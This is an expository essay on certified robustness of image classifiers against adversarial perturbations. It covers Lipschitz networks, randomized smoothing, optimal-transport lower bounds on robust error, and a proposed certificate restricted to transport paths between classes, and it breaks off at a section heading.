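# Robustness certificates that limit the attacker to the data distribution

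## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind to an input alters the output of a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Certificates belong to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model mislabels them. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace the problem back to spam filters, which spammers try to evade by altering their emails until they get through. Neural network researchers took up the problem in 2013 and 2014, when two groups independently showed that tiny, well-chosen changes to an image could change the label a network gave it.

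Most certificates cover every change to an input below a certain size, whatever its direction. But some small changes turn an input into a different kind of thing, while some large ones don't. A smaller body of work therefore proves robustness against attackers who are constrained in some way by the data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur in practice. The value of such a proof depends on the constraint and on what happens when an attacker ignores it.

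An image is a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. A perturbation is the difference between an altered input and the original. A class-conditional distribution is the distribution of the inputs that belong to one class, for instance all cat photographs with their relative frequencies. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, either to each input or to the inputs as a whole. For a single input x, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, write the threat model as a region A(x) that contains every altered version of x the attacker can produce. A classifier f is robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x), and a certificate is a proof that this condition holds. If the threat model covers a collection of inputs as a whole,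 the certificate instead proves that accuracy stays above a stated level.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. A certificate guarantees only that the label doesn't change, so correctness has to be checked separately. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified classifiers, points out that a model that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate there, which guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighborhood.

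### Proofs and attacks

An alternative to proving that a classifier is robust is to attack it. Starting from x, an algorithm searches for the smallest change that flips the label. If it finds one at distance 0.8, the classifier is not robust out to 0.8, but a better search might have found one at 0.4. As Hein and Andriushchenko explain, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the change needed, and a certificate gives a lower bound. With a certificate of 0.3 and an attack at 0.8, the distance to the nearest flip is between 0.3 and 0.8.

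Over a whole test set, accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a correct label and a certificate, is a lower bound. Relying on the upper bound has made weak defenses look robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a cycle in which researchers proposed defenses that withstood the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

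Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are different properties. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier, which splits the space with a flat boundary, is trivial to certify because a formula gives the distance from any input to the boundary, but that distance may be tiny. For standard neural networks, deciding whether any perturbation within a given distance flips the label is NP-complete, which in practice rules out exact checks on large networks. Most certificates are therefore conservative, meaning that they may miss some robust inputs but must never certify an input that is not robust.

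A certificate's guarantee holds only if the software correctly implements the theorem. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues examined the code of a published certifier and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed within the certified distance. A common numerical shortcut can also inflate the certified distance. It approaches a network's sensitivity from below, so stopping early underestimates the sensitivity.

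A certificate covers every change in the threat model, whether malicious or accidental. It therefore also holds for sensor noise or a failing camera, as long as the resulting error is within the threat model.

### Two ways to certify a ball

The usual threat model is a norm ball, the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input, the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a change and ε is the radius. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. Norm balls are so common that the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes certifiable robustness in terms of them. The certified radius of an input is the radius of the ball within which the prediction provably stays the same.

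One way to obtain a radius is to limit how fast the classifier's score can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output changes by no more than the distance its input moves. Consider a two-class classifier with a 1-Lipschitz score F(x) that predicts "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. If F(x) = 0.6, no move shorter than 0.6 can bring the score down to zero, so the prediction stays "cat" within that distance. The certificate is |F(x)|, which follows directly from the score already computed for the prediction.

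A network with several classes produces one score per class, and the certificate depends on the margin between the highest score and the second highest. If the vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 distance, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 for each unit the input moves, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the radius is the margin divided by √2L.

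Every ordinary feed-forward network has some such L, but nobody knows its exact value, and the easy estimate, the product of the layers' sensitivities, is far too large to be useful. Designers therefore constrain each layer to be 1-Lipschitz, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. A large margin does not prove robustness unless its rate of change is known, as Brau and colleagues illustrate with one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

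*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports recent results for such networks. Its largest CIFAR-10 model labels 92.7% of unaltered test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At this small radius, an attacker can shift a single color value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. On ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes, certified accuracy was 41.2% at the same radius, and a separate model reached 22.4% at radius 1.

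The other main route leaves the network alone and changes how one queries it. Randomized smoothing takes any base classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and returns the label that wins the vote. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

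R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it turns a probability into the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius about 1.16. At p = 0.9 the radius drops to 0.64.

The proof finds the worst base classifier among all those that vote for the winning label with probability p around x. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation δ. After the shift, it still votes for the label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier in this set votes for the label at least as often, so all of them keep a majority for it within that distance. The bound is also tight, because p alone is not enough to certify a larger ball.

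In practice nobody knows p exactly either. One draws a large sample of noisy copies, counts the votes and computes a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α, so the certificate also holds only with that probability. Hu and colleagues criticize smoothing for this and for needing thousands or tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. But Cohen and colleagues had already used smoothing to certify 37% of ImageNet images at radius 1 in 2019, well above the 22.4% that the deterministic network reached seven years later, though the two guarantees are of different kinds.

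A high noise level σ makes large radii possible but hides detail that the classifier needs, which lowers accuracy at small radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the best noise level varies widely from image to image, and they use a separate smoothed model to set it for each input. On ImageNet, they report relative gains over earlier methods of 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at radius 1 and 9.1% at radius 1.5.

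Both routes limit how fast a score can change as the input changes. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. Smoothing gets this limit from the noise, while a 1-Lipschitz network has one built in. Both routes also treat all directions alike. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing yields only round ℓ2 balls, and that researchers have looked for ways to certify regions of other shapes.

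### Where a ball fits badly

Suppose a classifier sorts bolts into "short" and "long" using each bolt's length in millimeters and the brightness of its photograph on a scale from 0 to 255. The true dividing line is 50 millimeters. Take a bolt of length 50.4 and brightness 120. A ball of radius 1 around it contains the point with length 49.6 and the same brightness, which is a short bolt. The ball is too large in the direction of length, so a certificate of radius 1 would guarantee a mistake by proving that the classifier also calls this short bolt long.

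The same ball is far too small in the direction of brightness. Someone could turn up the lamp by 50 units without making the bolt any longer, but the certificate covers a change of only 1. Changing the radius doesn't help. A ball with a radius below 0.4 doesn't cross the dividing line, but it covers even less of the harmless change in brightness. A ball with a radius of 50 covers that change, but it requires the same label for bolts of almost any length.

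Both faults occur with real images. When Hein and Andriushchenko trained classifiers to resist larger perturbations, some of the changes needed to flip the prediction grew so large that they also changed the true class, which made the new prediction correct. Rowe and colleagues studied the opposite fault, using small rotations and shifts that preserve an image's label but change many pixel values by more than the usual ℓ∞ ball allows. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations kept 53.0% accuracy under a strong ℓ∞ attack, 18.5% under rotations and shifts, and 3.5% under both combined. A model with no defense kept 25.9% under rotations and shifts. These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

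For the bolts, we can fix this by stretching the ball into an ellipse that is long in brightness and narrow in length. This works because there are only two directions and we know which one matters. An image has thousands of directions, and the harmless ones differ from image to image, so we need information about which ones are harmless, and the data are the natural place to look for it.

### Couplings and optimal transport

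Much of the work that follows compares two distributions using a coupling, which pairs all the mass of one with all the mass of the other. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the coupling with the lowest average cost, where the cost of a pair is often the distance between its two points.

Suppose one distribution on a line has half its mass at 0 and half at 2, and a second has half at 1 and half at 5. Sending 0 to 1 and 2 to 5 means moves of 1 and 3, an average distance of 2. Sending 0 to 5 and 2 to 1 means moves of 5 and 1, an average of 3. A coupling may also split the mass at a point. If a share t of the mass at 0 goes to 1 and the rest to 5, the mass at 2 must fill what is left at 1 and 5, and the average distance is 3 − t. This is smallest at t = 1, which is the first pairing.

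That lowest cost is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The optimal pairing here sends each point to a single point, so we can write it as a function T with T(0) = 1 and T(2) = 5. Such a function is called a transport map.

A 1-Lipschitz function F cannot change by more than the distance between two points. For any coupling of two distributions, the mean of F over one therefore exceeds its mean over the other by at most the average distance between paired points. For example, if F(x) = x, its mean over 1 and 5 is 3 and its mean over 0 and 2 is 1, so every pairing of the first two points with the second two has an average distance of at least 2. Brau and colleagues cite the general result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, by which the largest such difference in means over all 1-Lipschitz functions equals the Wasserstein distance.

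Couplings serve three purposes in this field, which the same four points can illustrate. Suppose 0 and 2 are inputs of one class and 1 and 5 are inputs of another. An attacker who can move any input by 0.5 can move both 0 and 1 to 0.5, where no classifier can label both correctly. Pairing off such conflicts between the two classes gives the best accuracy any classifier could reach against this attacker. This limit is a property of the classification problem and places no new restriction on the attacker.

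A coupling between the same two classes can also supply attack directions. The threat model then lets the attacker move each point along the line to its partner, 0 toward 1 and 2 toward 5, and a certificate covers only those moves.

Suppose instead that the clean inputs are 0 and 2, and the attacker changes them to 1 and 5. A bound on the Wasserstein distance now limits how far the attacker can move the inputs on average. A bound of 2 allows this attack, since the moves of 1 and 3 average 2, but a norm ball of radius 2 around each input forbids it, because one input moves by 3. The attacker can move some inputs less and others more, so the guarantee covers average performance but not any single prediction.

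Data can improve a certificate without limiting the attacker. Hu and colleagues added artificially generated images to the training set of one CIFAR-10 network, and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. The added images helped to build a better classifier, but the proof still covers every point in the ball, including points that don't resemble any real photograph.

### Realistic inputs and realistic attackers

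The usual argument for restricting the attacker is that a norm ball is unrealistic. This can mean two things, one of which is that the ball contains inputs that could not plausibly have come from the data distribution. Hein and Andriushchenko already allow for a mild version of this restriction. Their definition of an adversarial example requires the altered input to belong to a constraint set C, for instance the inputs whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their proof needs to examine only the part of the ball inside C. Limiting the attacker to the data distribution amounts to choosing a much smaller C. The attacker then has fewer points to choose from, so the certifiable radius stays the same or grows, even though the classifier has not become more stable. The proof does not cover points outside C.

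"Realistic" may also mean that an attacker with a motive, certain tools and limited access would actually make the change. Such an attacker has no reason to stay near natural data. A spammer who only needs an email to be delivered may pad it with strings of unrelated words that no ordinary correspondent would write. A filter proved safe against every message that resembles last year's mail is still open to this attack. Conversely, a photograph of the same street under snow is a plausible input, but hardly any attacker could bring it about. Rowe and colleagues add that a real adversary need not keep to one threat model, which is why they tested rotations and pixel changes together. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, discusses data that drift on their own and says that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that such natural changes do not imply.

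## How far does the distance between classes limit any classifier?

If an attacker can move inputs from two classes to the same point, any classifier will make some errors. The minimum error depends on how far apart the classes are and on the attacker's budget, which is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates this minimum exactly for two equally common classes. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of a similar theorem and works out further cases. In both papers, the attacker may move an input anywhere in the norm ball around it, so the minimum error also limits the accuracy that any certificate for that ball could prove.

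### The pairing cost

Take one input from each class. The pair costs 0 if the attacker can make the two inputs meet, meaning that some point lies within the budget ε of both, and 1 otherwise. Where two inputs can always meet halfway, the cost is 0 exactly when they are at most 2ε apart. Let D be the lowest average cost over all couplings of the two classes. The lowest robust error, the smallest share of inputs that any classifier gets wrong under the worst allowed changes, is then

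½(1 − D).

If no pair can meet, D = 1 and the lowest error is zero. If some coupling gives every input a partner it can meet, D = 0 and no classifier does better than random guessing. With a budget of zero, two inputs meet only if they are identical, so D is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The formula then gives the Bayes error, the lowest error possible without an attacker.

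Suppose class A has half its inputs at 0 and half at 3, class B has half at 1 and half at 6, and the attacker's budget is 0.6. The attacker can move inputs from different classes to the same point if they are at most 1.2 apart, which is true only of 0 and 1. The best coupling pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 6. Half of these pairs cannot be moved together, so D = ½, and every classifier errs on at least a quarter of the inputs under attack.

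### Why the limit is exact

The coupling also gives the attacker a strategy. The attacker looks up each input's partner and, if both can be moved to a common point, moves the input there. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the input unchanged. In the example, 0 and 1 both move to 0.5, where any label is wrong for one of them. In general, the attacker can do this for a share 1 − D of each class, and the classifier errs on at least half of these inputs, so its error is at least ½(1 − D).

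Any coupling gives a valid lower bound in this way, and the optimal transport coupling gives the highest one. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier is in use, because the attack is the same for all of them. Knowing the attack doesn't help the defender.

To show that the bound is exact, we also need a classifier that reaches it. Pydi and Jog get one from Strassen's theorem, a standard result on couplings. For a set S, let A(S) be the share of class A that lies in S, and let B(S, 2ε) be the share of class B that lies within 2ε of S. By the theorem, D is the largest value of A(S) − B(S, 2ε) over all closed sets S. The classifier uses a set S that reaches this value, and labels every point within ε of S as "A" and every other point as "B".

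An input of class A that starts in S stays within ε of S whatever the attacker does, so it keeps its correct label. An input of class B can end up in the "A" region only if it starts within 2ε of S. The classifier therefore misclassifies at most a fraction 1 − A(S) of class A and at most a fraction B(S, 2ε) of class B. The average of these two bounds is ½(1 − D).

In the example, S consists of the points 0 and 3. The classifier labels inputs "A" from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 2.4 to 3.6, and "B" elsewhere. The attacker can push 1 down to 0.6 but cannot change the label of 0, 3 or 6, so the error is a quarter. With a boundary at 0.5 instead, halfway between 0 and 1, the classifier would still label every unaltered input correctly, but the attacker could push 0 above the boundary and 1 below it, raising the error to a half.

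Bhagoji and colleagues note that, for finitely many points, their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on graphs. The graph has a line between every two points of different classes that can meet, and a classifier must fail on at least one end of each line. By the theorem, the smallest number of points that covers all the lines equals the largest number of lines that share no point. At a budget of 1, the point 1 can meet both 0 and 3, which makes two lines. The point 1 is on both lines, so the classifier only has to fail there, and the lowest error is still a quarter. At a budget of 1.5, 3 and 6 can meet as well. The lines 0–1 and 3–6 share no point, so the classifier has to fail on two of the four points, and the lowest error is a half.

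The pairing cost does not depend on how far apart two inputs are once they are out of reach, so the best coupling can differ from the one that minimizes average distance. Pydi and Jog also use the Wasserstein distance W to show that the lowest error is at least ½(1 − W/2ε), but they find such bounds often too loose to be useful. For the four points, W = 2, so at a budget of ε = 0.6 the bound is negative and rules out nothing. At ε = 1.5 the bound is 1/6, while the actual lowest error is 1/2.

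### Normal distributions

Now suppose the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centered at 1 for the upper class and at −1 for the lower class. Without an attacker, the best rule is to classify by the sign of the input, which is wrong for about 0.159 of inputs. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the upper class down by 0.5 and the lower class up by 0.5. This moves the centers to 0.5 and −0.5 and raises the lowest possible error to about 0.309. The sign rule achieves this error, since an upper-class input can end up negative only if it starts below 0.5, which happens with probability 0.309.

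For two normal classes with standard deviation σ and centers a distance 2m apart, the lowest error any classifier can achieve against an attacker with budget ε is Q((m − ε)/σ), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. At ε = m, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, and the error reaches one half. Pydi and Jog observe that beyond that point the sign rule is worse than always giving the same answer. With centers at 1 and −1, σ = 1 and a budget of 1.5, the sign rule errs on 69% of inputs.

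Normal classes also show why the choice of coupling matters. Pydi and Jog consider two with variance 1, centers at 0 and 1, and an attack budget of 0.1. The obvious coupling shifts every point by 1. Since every shift is longer than 0.2, the transport cost is 1, the maximum, and the lower bound on the error is zero. The best coupling pairs as much mass as possible over distances of at most 0.2. The remaining mass, about 0.31, is its transport cost, which puts the lowest error at about 0.345.

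Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of normally distributed classes with many features. If the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of β, the best attack moves each feature's center toward zero by β, and a feature whose center is within β of zero becomes useless for telling the classes apart. For example, one strong feature might be centered at 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a hundred weak ones at 0.2 and −0.2, all independent and with variance 1. Without an attacker, a classifier that combines them all errs on 1.3% of inputs. A budget of 0.2 makes the hundred weak features useless and moves the strong one's centers to 0.8 and −0.8, which raises the lowest possible error to 21.2%.

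The classifier that reaches 21.2% error under attack uses only the strong feature, and it errs on 15.9% of inputs without an attack. The classifier that is best without an attack errs on 36.0% under attack. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness can therefore follow from the data and the threat model alone. Bhagoji and colleagues show that this trade-off disappears when the attacker's norm has the same shape as the spread of the data. In that case, a single classifier is optimal at every budget.

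Couplings also work for threat models that limit how many features the attacker changes but not by how much. In *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022) study inputs with d features, each equal to c/√d for one class or −c/√d for the other, plus noise. The attacker may change k features by any amount. One classifier scores how strongly each feature favors one label, discards the k highest and k lowest scores and adds up the rest. As d grows, the attacker gains nothing against this classifier if k grows more slowly than √d. If k grows faster than √d, no classifier does better than guessing.

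The second half of this result comes from coupling the two classes one feature at a time so that their values agree as often as possible. The two values of each feature differ with a probability of order 1/√d, so about √d features have to change to turn an input of one class into an input of the other. With 10,000 features, c = 1 and standard normal noise, about 80 features have to change on average.

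### Limits computed from images

Nobody knows the distributions of real images, so researchers compute D on a sample. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in each data set, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between every pair of images from the two classes, gave a pair a score of 0 if its distance was at most twice the budget, and used a standard program to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score.

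Under ℓ∞ attacks, the lowest possible error on MNIST was zero at almost every budget below 0.5. It jumps to one half at 0.5 because pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. Robust training, in which the network learns from attacked images, was effective on MNIST up to a budget of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to a budget of 0.2, twice the largest budget at which existing defenses had worked.

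Under ℓ2 attacks, robust training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Below these values, the trained networks' error still exceeded the theoretical minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues measured the networks' error with a particular attack, and a stronger attack could only widen the gap.

For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 5), Pydi and Jog found that the lowest possible error on their sample was zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 3. That ℓ2 budget is more than twenty times the radius of 36/255 at which Hu and colleagues certify their CIFAR-10 networks, though those networks have to tell ten classes apart. On these figures, the distance between sampled images does not limit certified accuracy.

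Pydi and Jog doubted that a perfect classifier exists at such large budgets, so they repeated the calculation with Gaussian noise around each image. When the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes, the lowest possible error at an ℓ2 budget of 3 was at least 0.25. But with this much noise, the lowest possible error for two images at the average distance is 0.159 even without an attacker, the same as for the normal classes centered at 1 and −1. The bound also applies only to labeling noisy images, so it doesn't cover a network that trains on noisy images and then labels clean ones.

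*Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives an algorithm that also handles samples of unequal size. It draws a line between any two inputs of different classes that the threat model links, then finds the largest set of lines in which no two share an input. It estimates D as the share of inputs left unmatched, averaged over the two classes. For the four points, one of the two inputs in each class is unmatched, so the estimate is again ½. The matching is also the attack plan, and the lines can represent attacks that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels.

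For attacks limited by distance, Dohmatob links inputs that are at most ε apart, while the other two papers use 2ε. The narrower rule counts only pairs in which one input can move all the way to the other. If both inputs can move by ε, the rule gives a valid bound that may be too low. For the four points at a budget of 0.6, it gives zero instead of a quarter. Dohmatob also warns that the formula is only a lower bound for some threat models, and that it is exact for distance-based attacks if there is always a point midway between two inputs. This condition fails if inputs must be whole numbers. At a budget of 0.5, 0 and 1 are within 2ε of each other, but no whole number is within 0.5 of both.

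These limits can be above zero even if some classifier labels every unaltered input correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues contrast them with theorems based on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional data to lie close to any large set. In those theorems, a classifier's errors under attack follow from errors it already makes on unaltered inputs.

### More than two classes

With three classes, the lowest possible error depends on more than which pairs of classes can meet. Suppose each class sits at one corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. With a budget of 0.55, the attacker can make any two classes meet, but not all three, because the center is about 0.577 from each corner. The best attack moves half of each class toward one neighbor and half toward the other, so the lowest possible error is 1/2. With a budget of 0.58, the attacker can move all three classes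 to the center, where any answer is wrong two-thirds of the time.

At the smaller budget, a classifier can reduce its error to a half only by choosing at random between two labels wherever two classes can meet. A classifier with fixed answers can protect only one corner, so it errs on two thirds of the inputs. With two classes, choosing at random doesn't help, because some classifier with fixed answers is always optimal.

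García Trillos and colleagues extended the theory to any number of classes in a series of papers, which *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) summarizes and builds on. The coupling of two distributions becomes a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which groups points from several distributions at once, and the attacker moves each group to a common point. Dai, Bhagoji and others (2023) compute the lowest possible error for finite data sets using a hypergraph, a graph in which one line can join three or more points.

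The classes need not be equally common either. Kim and Kwon use partial transport, which leaves some of the probability unpaired. For two classes and a fixed budget, the lowest error is the largest amount of probability that a partial coupling can pair at zero transport cost. In the four-point example, each point has probability ¼ and only one pair can meet, so the lowest error is again ¼.

### From a sample to the population

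The lowest error can change abruptly when the data change slightly. Kim and Kwon place three equally common classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), measure distance as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates, and set the budget to 1. The attacker can move all three classes to (0, 0), so the lowest error is 2/3. If the third class shifts even slightly left, the attacker can no longer make it overlap with either of the others, and the lowest error drops to 1/3. An estimate from a sample can therefore be far off even if the sampled points lie very close to the true ones.

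A more basic difficulty is that the calculation can greatly underestimate the lowest possible error in high dimensions. Suppose both classes follow the same standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has color values. No classifier can beat guessing, even without an attacker, so the lowest possible error is one half. But two random draws from this distribution are typically about 78 apart. In a sample of 2,000 from each class, an attacker who can move each point by up to 30 could make practically no pair from opposite classes meet, so the calculation would put the lowest error at zero.

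On average, the estimate is no higher than the true value. For a classifier chosen in advance, the robust error on a sample equals the true robust error on average. The estimate, however, is the minimum over all classifiers, chosen after seeing the sample, which can only lower the average. So a clearly positive estimate is good evidence that some error is unavoidable, but we can infer little about the population from an estimate of zero.

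Kim and Kwon begin to develop a statistical theory. To avoid the abrupt jumps, they replace the hard budget with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p greater than 1. They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate from n inputs varies around its own average approximately normally, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. This accounts for random variation from sampling, but the average may still differ from the true value. Kim and Kwon can center the result on a true value only after adding noise to the data, and that value is for the noisy distribution.

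The paper also bounds how much worse the classifier that is best on the sample does on the population than the classifier that is best on the population. In three or more dimensions, the general bound on the average gap shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes 2ᵈ times as much data, which is impractical for images if d counts every color value. For data confined to a bounded region, a second bound depends on the dimension of the data themselves and can be far tighter if the data manifold has few dimensions. Both are upper bounds, so the actual gap may be smaller.

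Even a correct limit of zero would not show that any given classifier is robust. If the ε-balls around sampled images of different classes never overlap, a classifier can reach zero error on the sample by storing every image and giving its label to everything within ε of it. This lookup table gives no useful prediction for a new photograph outside all the stored balls. The limit shows that a robust classifier is possible on the sampled inputs. Certifying a particular classifier still requires a proof about its own outputs, such as one that uses its margin and a Lipschitz constant.

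The limit also depends on which meeting points the attacker may use. The midpoint between a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse is a double exposure that hardly anyone would take for a natural photograph. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues covers reachable regions much more general than balls, so it still applies when such points are excluded. Suppose the attacker in the four-point example may produce only the inputs that occur in the data, which are 0, 1, 3 and 6. Then 0 and 1 can meet only if one moves all the way to the other, which takes a budget of 1 instead of 0.5. At a budget of 0.6, this restriction reduces the lowest possible error from a quarter to zero, even though the distance between the classes is unchanged.

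## What is guaranteed if attacks follow the transport from one class to another?

Bhagoji and colleagues use the transport between classes to limit what any classifier can achieve against an attacker who can move an input anywhere in a ball. The transport could instead limit the attacker, by letting an input move only along the straight line toward its partner. *Interpolation for Robust Learning* (2023) evaluates a model on the distributions that lie between the training distributions along the optimal transport, and uses the worst of them to create extra training data. This comes close to the idea but deals with whole distributions, and no published certificate for single inputs appears to restrict the attacker in this way. The definition below is therefore one way to make the idea exact, not an established standard.

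### The transport path

Let T be a transport map from class A to class B, and let x be an input of class A. The attacker may replace x only with a point of the form

x + t(T(x) − x), where 0 ≤ t ≤ τ.

Here t is the fraction of the way from x to its partner T(x), and τ is the largest fraction allowed. A path certificate at level τ proves that the classifier gives every point with t ≤ τ the same label as x. The attacker moves the input by t‖T(x) − x‖, so the same τ allows a longer move when the partner is farther away.

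Suppose, as in the earlier transport example, that T sends 0 and 2 in class A to 1 and 5 in class B. A classifier answers "B" between 0.5 and 1.5 and above 3.5, and "A" everywhere else. The input 2 keeps its label as it moves toward 5 until it reaches 3.5, which is a move of 1.5 and halfway along its path, so a path certificate holds at every level below ½. A move of just over 0.5 to the left would flip the label, but the threat model excludes it.

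Once T is known, such a certificate is fairly easy to compute, because a line has only one dimension. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm called ExactLine for networks built from linear layers and simple units such as ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Along a line, the input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate, and the algorithm cuts the line wherever one of these inputs crosses zero. It then passes the pieces to the next layer and cuts them again in the same way. On each final piece, every class score is a linear function of t, so a simple equation gives the first t at which another class's score equals that of the originally predicted class.

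Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that turns a person's age and income into a loan-approval score and a premium. The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. Before the ReLUs, the two outputs along this line are −1 + 3t and 4 − 6t, so the algorithm cuts the line at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3. If the outputs were the scores of two classes, they would be equal at t = 5/9, and a path certificate would hold at every level below 5/9.

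Testing many points along the line is not enough for a proof. In a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, sampling missed a stretch of "strong left" advice within a range of "weak left", but ExactLine found it. The number of pieces can grow as dˡ for l ReLU layers of d units each, but ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Alternatively, a verifier can bound the outputs over a whole range of inputs, though according to *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019), verifiers based on linear bounds can't certify a large range in one pass and have to split it.

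### What the map leaves open

Choosing T is harder because the best choice depends on how we measure cost. Suppose class A is at 0 and 2 and class B is at 3 and 5. Both possible pairings have an average distance of 3. If the cost is squared distance, the best map sends 0 to 3 and 2 to 5, with an average cost of 9 instead of 13. If the cost depends only on whether two inputs can meet when each moves by 0.5, the best map sends 2 to 3 and 0 to 5. With a class boundary at 2.5, the input 2 can move by 0.5 before its label flips. This is a sixth of the way to 5 but half of the way to 3, so the certified level depends on the cost even though the classifier is the same. In more than one dimension, the cost can also change the direction of the path.

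The map also depends on the sample. If class A is at 0, 2 and 4 and class B is at 1, 3 and 5, the best map moves every input of class A to the right by 1. If class A gains an input at 6 and class B gains one at −1, the best map moves every input of class A to the left by 1 instead. The old certificates don't cover the new paths.

A map computed from a sample doesn't assign a partner to a new photograph, so we need a rule to extend it. Gai, Wang and Zhang explain in *OTAD* (2024) that for the squared-distance cost, a map exists if the first distribution has a density, and it is the gradient of a convex function. But the map can jump if the other class occupies a region that is not convex, such as two separate clumps, so two almost identical inputs may have partners that look nothing alike. Choosing the right map also requires the input's true class, which is unknown when the classifier is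 in use. If we use the predicted label instead, we apply a map made for another class to any misclassified input.

Each pair of classes has its own transport problem. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 form 45 pairs, and the thousand classes of ImageNet form 499,500. An input from CIFAR-10 therefore has nine paths, one to each other class, and a certificate for one path does not cover the other eight.

At t = 1, the attacker has turned x into a real input of the other class, so a certificate at level 1 would guarantee that the classifier mislabels one end of the path. The true label changes somewhere before t = 1, but the transport does not determine where. For example, if a bolt of 50.4 millimeters has a partner of 48.4 millimeters, and the true line between "long" and "short" is 50, the true label changes at t = 0.2. A certificate at level ½ would then prove that the classifier calls a bolt of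 49.4 millimeters long, although it is short. With photographs, the points in between are two images overlaid, which may have no correct label.

Finally, the path is a line with no volume in the space around x, so random noise almost surely takes an image off it. Even saving the attacked image can do so, because ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding to those numbers usually moves the image slightly off the path, where the guarantee doesn't cover it.

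### Training a classifier with the transport problem

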